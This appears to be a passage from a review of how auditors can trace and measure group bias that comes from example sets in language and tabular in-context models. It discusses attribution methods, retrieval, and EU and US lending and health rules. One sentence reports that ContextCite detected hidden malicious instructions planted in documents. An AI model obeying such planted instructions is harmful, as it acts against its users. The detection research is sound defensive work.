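### Removing random subsets

ContextCite estimates the effect of each part of a prompt from a limited number of runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) designed it for documents, but it can treat each past case as one part. It has three steps:

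1. Remove a random subset of the parts, with each part equally likely to stay or go, and record the probability of the model's original answer. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
2. Convert each probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a linear formula that predicts this number from which parts were present. The fitting method, called lasso, sets small coefficients to zero.
3. Use each part's coefficient as its score.

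The researchers validated the scores by removing the highest-scoring parts and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing new random subsets. In question answering and summarizing, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods, even with only 32 runs. When a document contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

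Bias from an unfair lending record is harder to trace than the effect of one hidden instruction. If the bias comes from 80 refusals that each have a small effect, lasso may set all of their scores to zero. *Cited but Unused* also tested ContextCite on one model and found an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance.

For a short prompt, an auditor can calculate exact leave-one-out scores and Shapley values for the gap instead of estimating them, at least for one order of the examples. Eight past cases have only 256 subsets, as many as the largest number of runs in the ContextCite experiments, so the auditor can run the model on every subset.

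The amount of computation matters more for long inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of answers in long conversations, used 64 runs for each ContextCite calculation but one for methods that read attention weights. Averaging attention weights is unreliable because some attention heads are much better indicators than others of what influenced the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore remove random parts from a set of training prompts and learn how much to rely on each head. After that, a new prompt needs no further removals. They report that this works about as well as methods that remove parts from every new prompt. Neither ContextCite's original paper nor this one tests its method on gaps between groups.

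### Influence scores

*DETAIL* builds on the idea that a language model fits something like a temporary regression to its examples. The method fits a ridge regression that predicts each example's label from the model's internal representation at the last token before that label. It then uses a standard formula, the influence function, to estimate how the error on a new case would change if one example had slightly more weight. This takes one run of the model and a few seconds of calculation.

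In a test on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the researchers removed 10 of 20 examples. Accuracy was 74.7% when they kept the examples with the best scores and 65.4% when they removed examples at random. Calculating the scores took 5 seconds, compared with 393 to 746 seconds for three older methods. Using scores from the open model Vicuna-7B to choose GPT-3.5's examples raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy over four datasets by about 18 points, so an auditor might be able to use an open model to study a commercial one. But the researchers had replaced the labels with meaningless letters to make the model rely on its examples, so the scores could be less accurate for meaningful labels like "approved".

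The method does not carry over to tabular models. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) changed 20% of the labels in support sets of up to 4,096 rows, drawn from 38 datasets. It then tested how well each method ranked the changed labels above the unchanged ones. The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | TabDPT | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DemoShapley, with eight random orders | 0.88 | 0.76 |
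| DETAIL | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| TICDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

TICDA also fits a ridge regression to internal representations, but it suits tables with many rows because it assumes that removing one row leaves the representations of the others unchanged. With 4,096 rows, those representations changed by about 0.5%. TICDA took 2 to 3 seconds, at least a hundred times faster than leave-one-out. Removing the 20% of rows that scored worst with TabICLv2 raised the balanced accuracy of TabPFN-3, a different model, from 59% to 65%.

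This method is unlikely to find a lender's unfair refusals. It scores how suspicious a label is by multiplying the regression's squared error on that row by a factor for how unusual the row is. Suppose the representations distinguish only the two groups, so the regression predicts 60% for group A and 20% for group B. An approval in group B then has a squared error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and a refusal has only $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The 20 fair approvals in group B would top the list of suspected errors, and the 40 unfair refusals would be at the bottom. If the lender deleted the suspicious rows, its support set would contain no approvals from group B.

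Representations that also distinguish good payers from bad could change this ranking. But Benihaddadene and colleagues tested the method on label errors introduced on purpose, and they measured accuracy, not gaps between groups. Random errors stand out because they conflict with the other rows, whereas the officers' unfair refusals are consistent with one another.

### Models whose example weights are visible

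Some table models make attribution easier by predicting with an explicit weighted average of past labels. In *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) built one such model, KernelICL, from TabICL. They replaced TabICL's last layers with a simple function that compares the new case with every past case and gives more weight to closer ones, then trained the modified model on synthetic tables.

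On 55 datasets, the main version was 82.9% accurate and took 43 seconds per dataset, compared with 83.1% and 0.6 seconds for a single run of TabICL. Most of the extra time was spent searching for the best setting. Without that search, the main version took 2 seconds and was almost as accurate.

Visible weights make it possible to divide a parity gap exactly among the past cases. Let $\bar{w}_i^A$ be the average weight of past case $i$ in predictions for members of group A, and $\bar{w}_i^B$ the same for group B. With approvals coded as 1 and refusals as 0, the gap in predicted approval rates is

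$$\sum_i \big(\bar{w}_i^A - \bar{w}_i^B\big)\, y_i.$$

The gap was 20 points in the earlier weighted vote, which counted cases from the applicant's own group three times as much as others. The middle column of the table shows how the formula divides this gap. The last column does the same after subtracting the overall approval rate of 40% from every label, which leaves the total unchanged because each applicant's weights add up to 1.

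| Past cases | Share of the gap, refusals coded as 0 | Share of the gap, measured from the overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 approvals, group A | +30 | +18 |
| 40 refusals, group A | 0 | −8 |
| 20 approvals, group B | −10 | −6 |
| 80 refusals, group B | 0 | +16 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The refusals in group B seem to contribute nothing under the first coding but account for 16 of the 20 points under the second. Both calculations are correct, but each compares the past cases with a different alternative. An auditor who says that certain cases caused a gap therefore needs to state the alternative. The second coding is more useful here because it compares each decision with the lender's average decision.

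Weights can mislead even when they are visible. In KernelICL, the labels also affect the earlier layers that calculate the weights, so changing one label can change the weights of other cases. The weights are also often spread over too many cases for a person to check. In the main version, about 29% of the support set effectively contributed to a prediction, or 2,900 people in a set of 10,000. A version that used only the five nearest cases was 81.3% accurate.

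In an example from Miftachov and colleagues' paper, KernelICL wrongly predicted diabetes for a 67-year-old. The three nearest patients had similar blood sugar levels and all had diabetes. The researchers write that these patients were much younger, which could warn a doctor to be careful, although one of them was 66. The researchers' tests covered accuracy and how concentrated the weights were, but not gaps between groups.

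Auditors can approximate the weights in some existing models. Biloš and colleagues took the attention weights from one late layer of TabPFNv2 and used them for a weighted vote among the example labels. The vote's results correlated with the model's own probabilities at 0.89 on average. When they replaced these weights with equal ones, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, so the model depends on them. The same vote failed for TabICLv2, which behaves as if it compares each new case with the average case of each class. A method that explains one table model well may therefore be wrong for another equally accurate one.

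### Auditing without group labels

Many lenders don't record the sensitive attribute. An auditor can still run the swap test by writing the group into the test prompt, either directly or through a name typical of that group. The test works only for models that accept such information, and it doesn't measure the gap between groups among the lender's real applicants.

To estimate that gap, the auditor might infer each person's group from their name and address. Errors in this inference usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose the two groups are the same size, the inference is right for 80% of each, and the model approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Among people inferred to be in group A, the approval rate is $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 20 = 52\%$. For inferred group B it is 28%, so the measured gap is 24 points instead of 40. Dividing by $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$ recovers the true gap,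 but only if the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, which is often not the case. For example, the inference may fail mostly for members of group B who live in group A's neighbourhoods, and the model may also treat them better because they live there.

An auditor can avoid this problem by asking a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily, although those who answer may differ from those who don't. The auditor can also cluster similar applicants, as Kim and colleagues did to retrain TabPFN-3, and look for clusters with unusually low approval rates. This may reveal people the model serves badly, but it won't show which group they belong to.

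### Support sets that change with every query

A system that searches for similar past cases selects a separate support set for each applicant, so the auditor needs a log of which cases it retrieved each time, with their labels, order and similarity scores. The counts should cover the examples retrieved for each group of applicants as well as the whole file of past cases.

Suppose 90% of the cases retrieved for each applicant come from that applicant's own group, and the search otherwise picks at random. The cases in the prompt then have an average approval rate of 56% for applicants from group A and 24% for applicants from group B. The search has recreated most of the 40-point gap in the files, even if the language model makes no use of group. Using the same random cases in every prompt would remove this difference.

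The swap test therefore needs two versions. In the first, the auditor changes the applicant's stated group but keeps the retrieved cases, which tests the model. In the second, the auditor also reruns the search, which tests the whole system. If decisions change only in the second version, the search is responsible.

Leave-one-out results also depend on where the case is deleted. Deleting it from the prompt leaves one fewer example, while deleting it from the database lets the next most similar case take its place. If that case has the same unfair label, the deletion may have almost no effect. For the same reason, an auditor who varies the bias in steps should change the labels in the whole database and repeat the search at every step.

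Fairness results from one retrieval system may not hold for another. Li and colleagues found that common ways of selecting medical examples had inconsistent and often contradictory effects on fairness across the two models they tested. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) varied the language model, the search method and the source of the documents, and found that retrieval often made models with up to 8 billion parameters less fair.

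Cleaning the database may not be enough either. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared databases with none, some or all of the openly biased material removed in *No Free Lunch*. They concluded that retrieval can undermine a model's fairness training even for users who are careful about bias. Their experiments covered retrieved documents in general, not labelled past decisions. A lender that removes every file with an openly prejudiced comment would still have the officers' refusals, which look like ordinary decisions.

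## Example sets in hospitals and banks: recorded use and legal duties

SAP sells TabPFN-3.5 to its customers, and the developers of TabPFN-2.5 list 100 published applications. These are developers' accounts, and they don't show how many banks or hospitals use such a model to decide on loans or treatments, since a published application may be a study of old records. The loan and medical experiments used stored or invented cases, so they can't document harm to people whom a bank refused or a hospital treated.

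Such harm would be hard to trace even if it were common. The examples don't change the model's weights, so after a decision the only evidence of them is whatever the lender saved. A refused applicant can't compare the decision with other people's. To find out whether the examples caused the refusal, an investigator would need the same examples in the same order, the same version of the model and a neutral set of examples for comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the bias in the cost-based hospital algorithm because they had its scores and the records of thousands of patients.

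### Are the examples training data?

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used in high-risk AI systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system, has fewer duties.

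The Act's definitions suit models that learn by changing their weights. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters" and input data as data "on the basis of which the system produces an output". If a model's weights stay fixed, a support set of a bank's past loans isn't used to fit parameters, but the system bases its output on those loans. On the plain wording, a support set is therefore input data.

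Different duties apply to the two kinds of data, so the classification matters. The table compares the European Commission's *Article 10*, which applies to providers, with its *Article 26*, which applies to deployers.

| Requirement for the data | Training, validation and testing data (Article 10) | Input data the deployer controls (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and sufficiently representative | Yes | Yes |
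| As free of errors as possible | Yes | No |
| Stated assumptions about what the data measure | Yes | No |
| Examination for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination | Yes | No |
| Measures to prevent and reduce those biases | Yes | No |

The invented lender could easily pass the Article 26 test because its files are relevant to lending and represent past applicants well. The files contain equal numbers of applicants from each group and accurately record what the officers decided, but a model that copied those decisions would repeat the officers' bias.

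A regulator could reply that the officers' decisions are not relevant data if the system's purpose is to predict repayment. That argument is reasonable, but Article 10 addresses the problem more directly by requiring providers to state what their labels measure. A provider would then have to explain why a refusal counts as evidence of a bad borrower, or why medical costs count as evidence of need.

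Article 26 would not help a refused applicant much with evidence either. Deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but not which past cases it used. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the article doesn't specify that these logs include the examples. Someone who complains after a year might find that the lender has deleted the logs. Deployers must also monitor the system, though banks can meet this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

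### Arguments for a broader reading

A court or regulator could still decide that the support set is training data, since it serves the same purpose. A claimant might cite von Oswald and colleagues, who showed that attention can fit a temporary linear model to the examples, and call that model's coefficients "learnable parameters". This argument seems weak, because the coefficients disappear after each prediction and the evidence for them comes from simplified transformers.

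A better argument is that the definition refers to training an AI *system*, not a model. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that the Act doesn't settle how the two are related. A bank could be said to complete the system when it adds its loan files. This argument is stronger if the bank keeps the same 10,000 rows in place for a year than if it pastes eight loans into a single prompt. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, similarly distinguish context for one request from a configuration that an organization maintains.

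The Commission's summary of Article 10 supports a broad reading, in which the requirements cover every dataset that a high-risk system uses, whether or not the system involves training a model. But the summary is not binding, and it conflicts with Article 10(6), which limits the requirements to testing data when a system uses no training techniques.

Paragraph 6 doesn't fit in-context learners well either, because TabPFN was trained, on synthetic tables. Read literally, Article 10 would require those tables to be sufficiently representative of loan applicants, but would not cover the real applicants in the support set.

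The literal reading also leads to different rules for similar products. The default version of Amazon's Mitra-v2 fine-tunes copies of the model on the customer's table, which makes the table training data. If two banks used the same biased table, one with Mitra-v2 and the other with a model whose weights stay fixed, only the first bank's table would have to meet the Article 10 requirements for training data.

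*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 10 assumes a finite dataset that exists before deployment. The paper is about autonomous agents, but the point also applies to a bank that adds new decisions to its support set every month. The Act requires providers to manage risks continuously, but the paper points out that the Act's data duties apply largely before deployment.

Article 10 covers testing data on every reading. If the provider takes test cases from the same loan files as the examples, it must examine those files for bias anyway. Under the literal reading, this would be the most direct way to have the officers' decisions examined, but only if the provider tests the system on the bank's own records.

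### When a bank is also the provider

A bank may have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Under Article 3, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own credit scorer by combining a general table model with its loan files would seem to be both. If the bank buys a finished credit scorer and only uploads its files, the vendor is more likely to be the provider.

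A vendor can't easily avoid the high-risk category by advertising its product for many purposes. According to *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines classify a whole system as high-risk if its broad purpose includes one high-risk use.

Replacing the examples might also count as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A vendor that expects customers to upload their own tables can plan for routine replacements in that assessment. A customer who replaces loan files with records of emergency patients would be changing the system's purpose.

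### The dates now in force

The duties in Articles 10 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start for credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them:

- Annex III systems, including credit scoring and emergency triage, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment, must comply from 2 August 2028.

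For the second kind, the Commission can limit Article 10 where the product rules already give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. This power does not cover Article 26.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation doesn't address whether new examples count as such a change. If they don't, a bank could start using a credit scorer in November 2027 and keep replacing its support set without either article applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

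Some hospital uses fall under Annex III because they control access to public services. In an example from the European Commission, a public authority's system that decides who is eligible for a mammogram is high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output to set priorities. An algorithm that ranks patients for extra help, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, would probably be high-risk if a public authority used it.

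### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The 2026 regulation's new Article 4a already helps auditors by allowing deployers to process especially sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. It does not require deployers to look for bias. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so ordinary data protection rules cover them.

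Before using sensitive data to correct bias, the deployer must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It also may not pass the sensitive data to other parties. A lender that wanted to test a commercial language model by writing real applicants' ethnicity into prompts might therefore have to run the model on its own computers, or use invented applicants. The lender must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. This requirement is hard to reconcile with FairPFN, which needs the sensitive attribute of every new applicant.

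European standards may eventually explain how to carry out such checks. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, outlines drafts that cover bias in data annotations, which would include labels such as "approved". But his working group was still asking for help with measures of bias. It had also decided not to standardize the earlier version of the permission to use sensitive data, partly because it didn't know how to standardize phrases like "strictly necessary".

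EU discrimination law applies separately from the AI Act, regardless of what counts as training data. Meding explains that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and that it requires no intent. A lender could therefore be liable if its model refuses people because the prompt names their ethnic group. If the model instead relies on postcodes, this would more likely be indirect discrimination, which the lender can justify by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

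### Lending rules in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that narrowed this protection by removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

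The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the CFPB had never before taken the position that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB argues that the words "on the basis of" in the Act do not refer to the effects of an action. The bureau says in its own summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Final Rule* (2026), that the amendments clarify what the Act requires.

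A lender that gives a model each applicant's race still risks a claim of unequal treatment. If the lender deletes that column and the model infers race from postcodes, the regulator's new position makes a claim much harder. In the earlier postcode example, most of the gap remained after the lender deleted the group column, and applicants would now find that remaining gap difficult to challenge under Regulation B. An applicant could argue that the lender knowingly reused decisions in which officers had deliberately treated group B differently. The courts would have to decide whether copying intentional discrimination through neutral columns is itself unequal treatment.

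The new rule may also make some remedies riskier than the bias they correct. Cherepanova and colleagues chose the share of positive examples in each prompt according to the person's sex, and FairPFN uses each applicant's group to make its prediction. An applicant could challenge either method as unequal treatment, even though it is meant to make results more equal. The filter that Kenfack and colleagues tested seems less open to this challenge, because it removes past cases whose group is easy to guess and doesn't require the new applicant's group.

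The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but it may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the change, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Rouzer's article was written for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule.

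### Guidance on banks' models

US bank supervisors also publish guidance on how banks should check their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that three federal regulators had replaced the 2011 version on 17 April 2026. The new guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, including for products that banks buy from vendors. For an in-context learner, a sensible validation would include the example set, because the model's predictions depend on it.

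The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's use of past loans in a language model's prompt. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. TabPFN seems to fit that definition, but the bulletin doesn't mention tabular foundation models, and a bank might argue that they are generative AI. Whether the guidance covers the use of the same loan files could therefore depend on the kind of model.

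Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit scoring models. In April they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

### Patient care tools in US hospitals

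US hospitals already have a more specific duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, explains that the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, even a paper triage flowchart. The rule would cover a prompt that contains past patients' cases if a hospital used it for such decisions. The duty falls on the organization that uses the tool, so it applies to a hospital even if another company trained the model.

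Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the rule has two practical requirements besides the general prohibition. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A prompt that states the patient's age would meet this description. A support set with medical costs as its labels and no column for race might not, although the general prohibition would still apply. The cost-based algorithm did not use race, so a hospital that looked only for sensitive inputs could have missed it.

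How actively the government will enforce the rule is less clear. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and undergone a major reorganization. In June 2026, HHS (2026) published a notice about parts of the rule that a federal court had struck down. According to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*, those parts extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on patient care tools is separate and appears to remain in force.

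If the support set is part of a medical device, the device's maker may also need to plan changes to it. The US Food and Drug Administration allows makers to specify modifications in advance in a predetermined change control plan, which could describe how the maker will select and check new examples. However, Afdideh and colleagues caution that audits of past and current submissions found gaps in the technical details that reviewers would need to judge a model's reliability and how it had changed.
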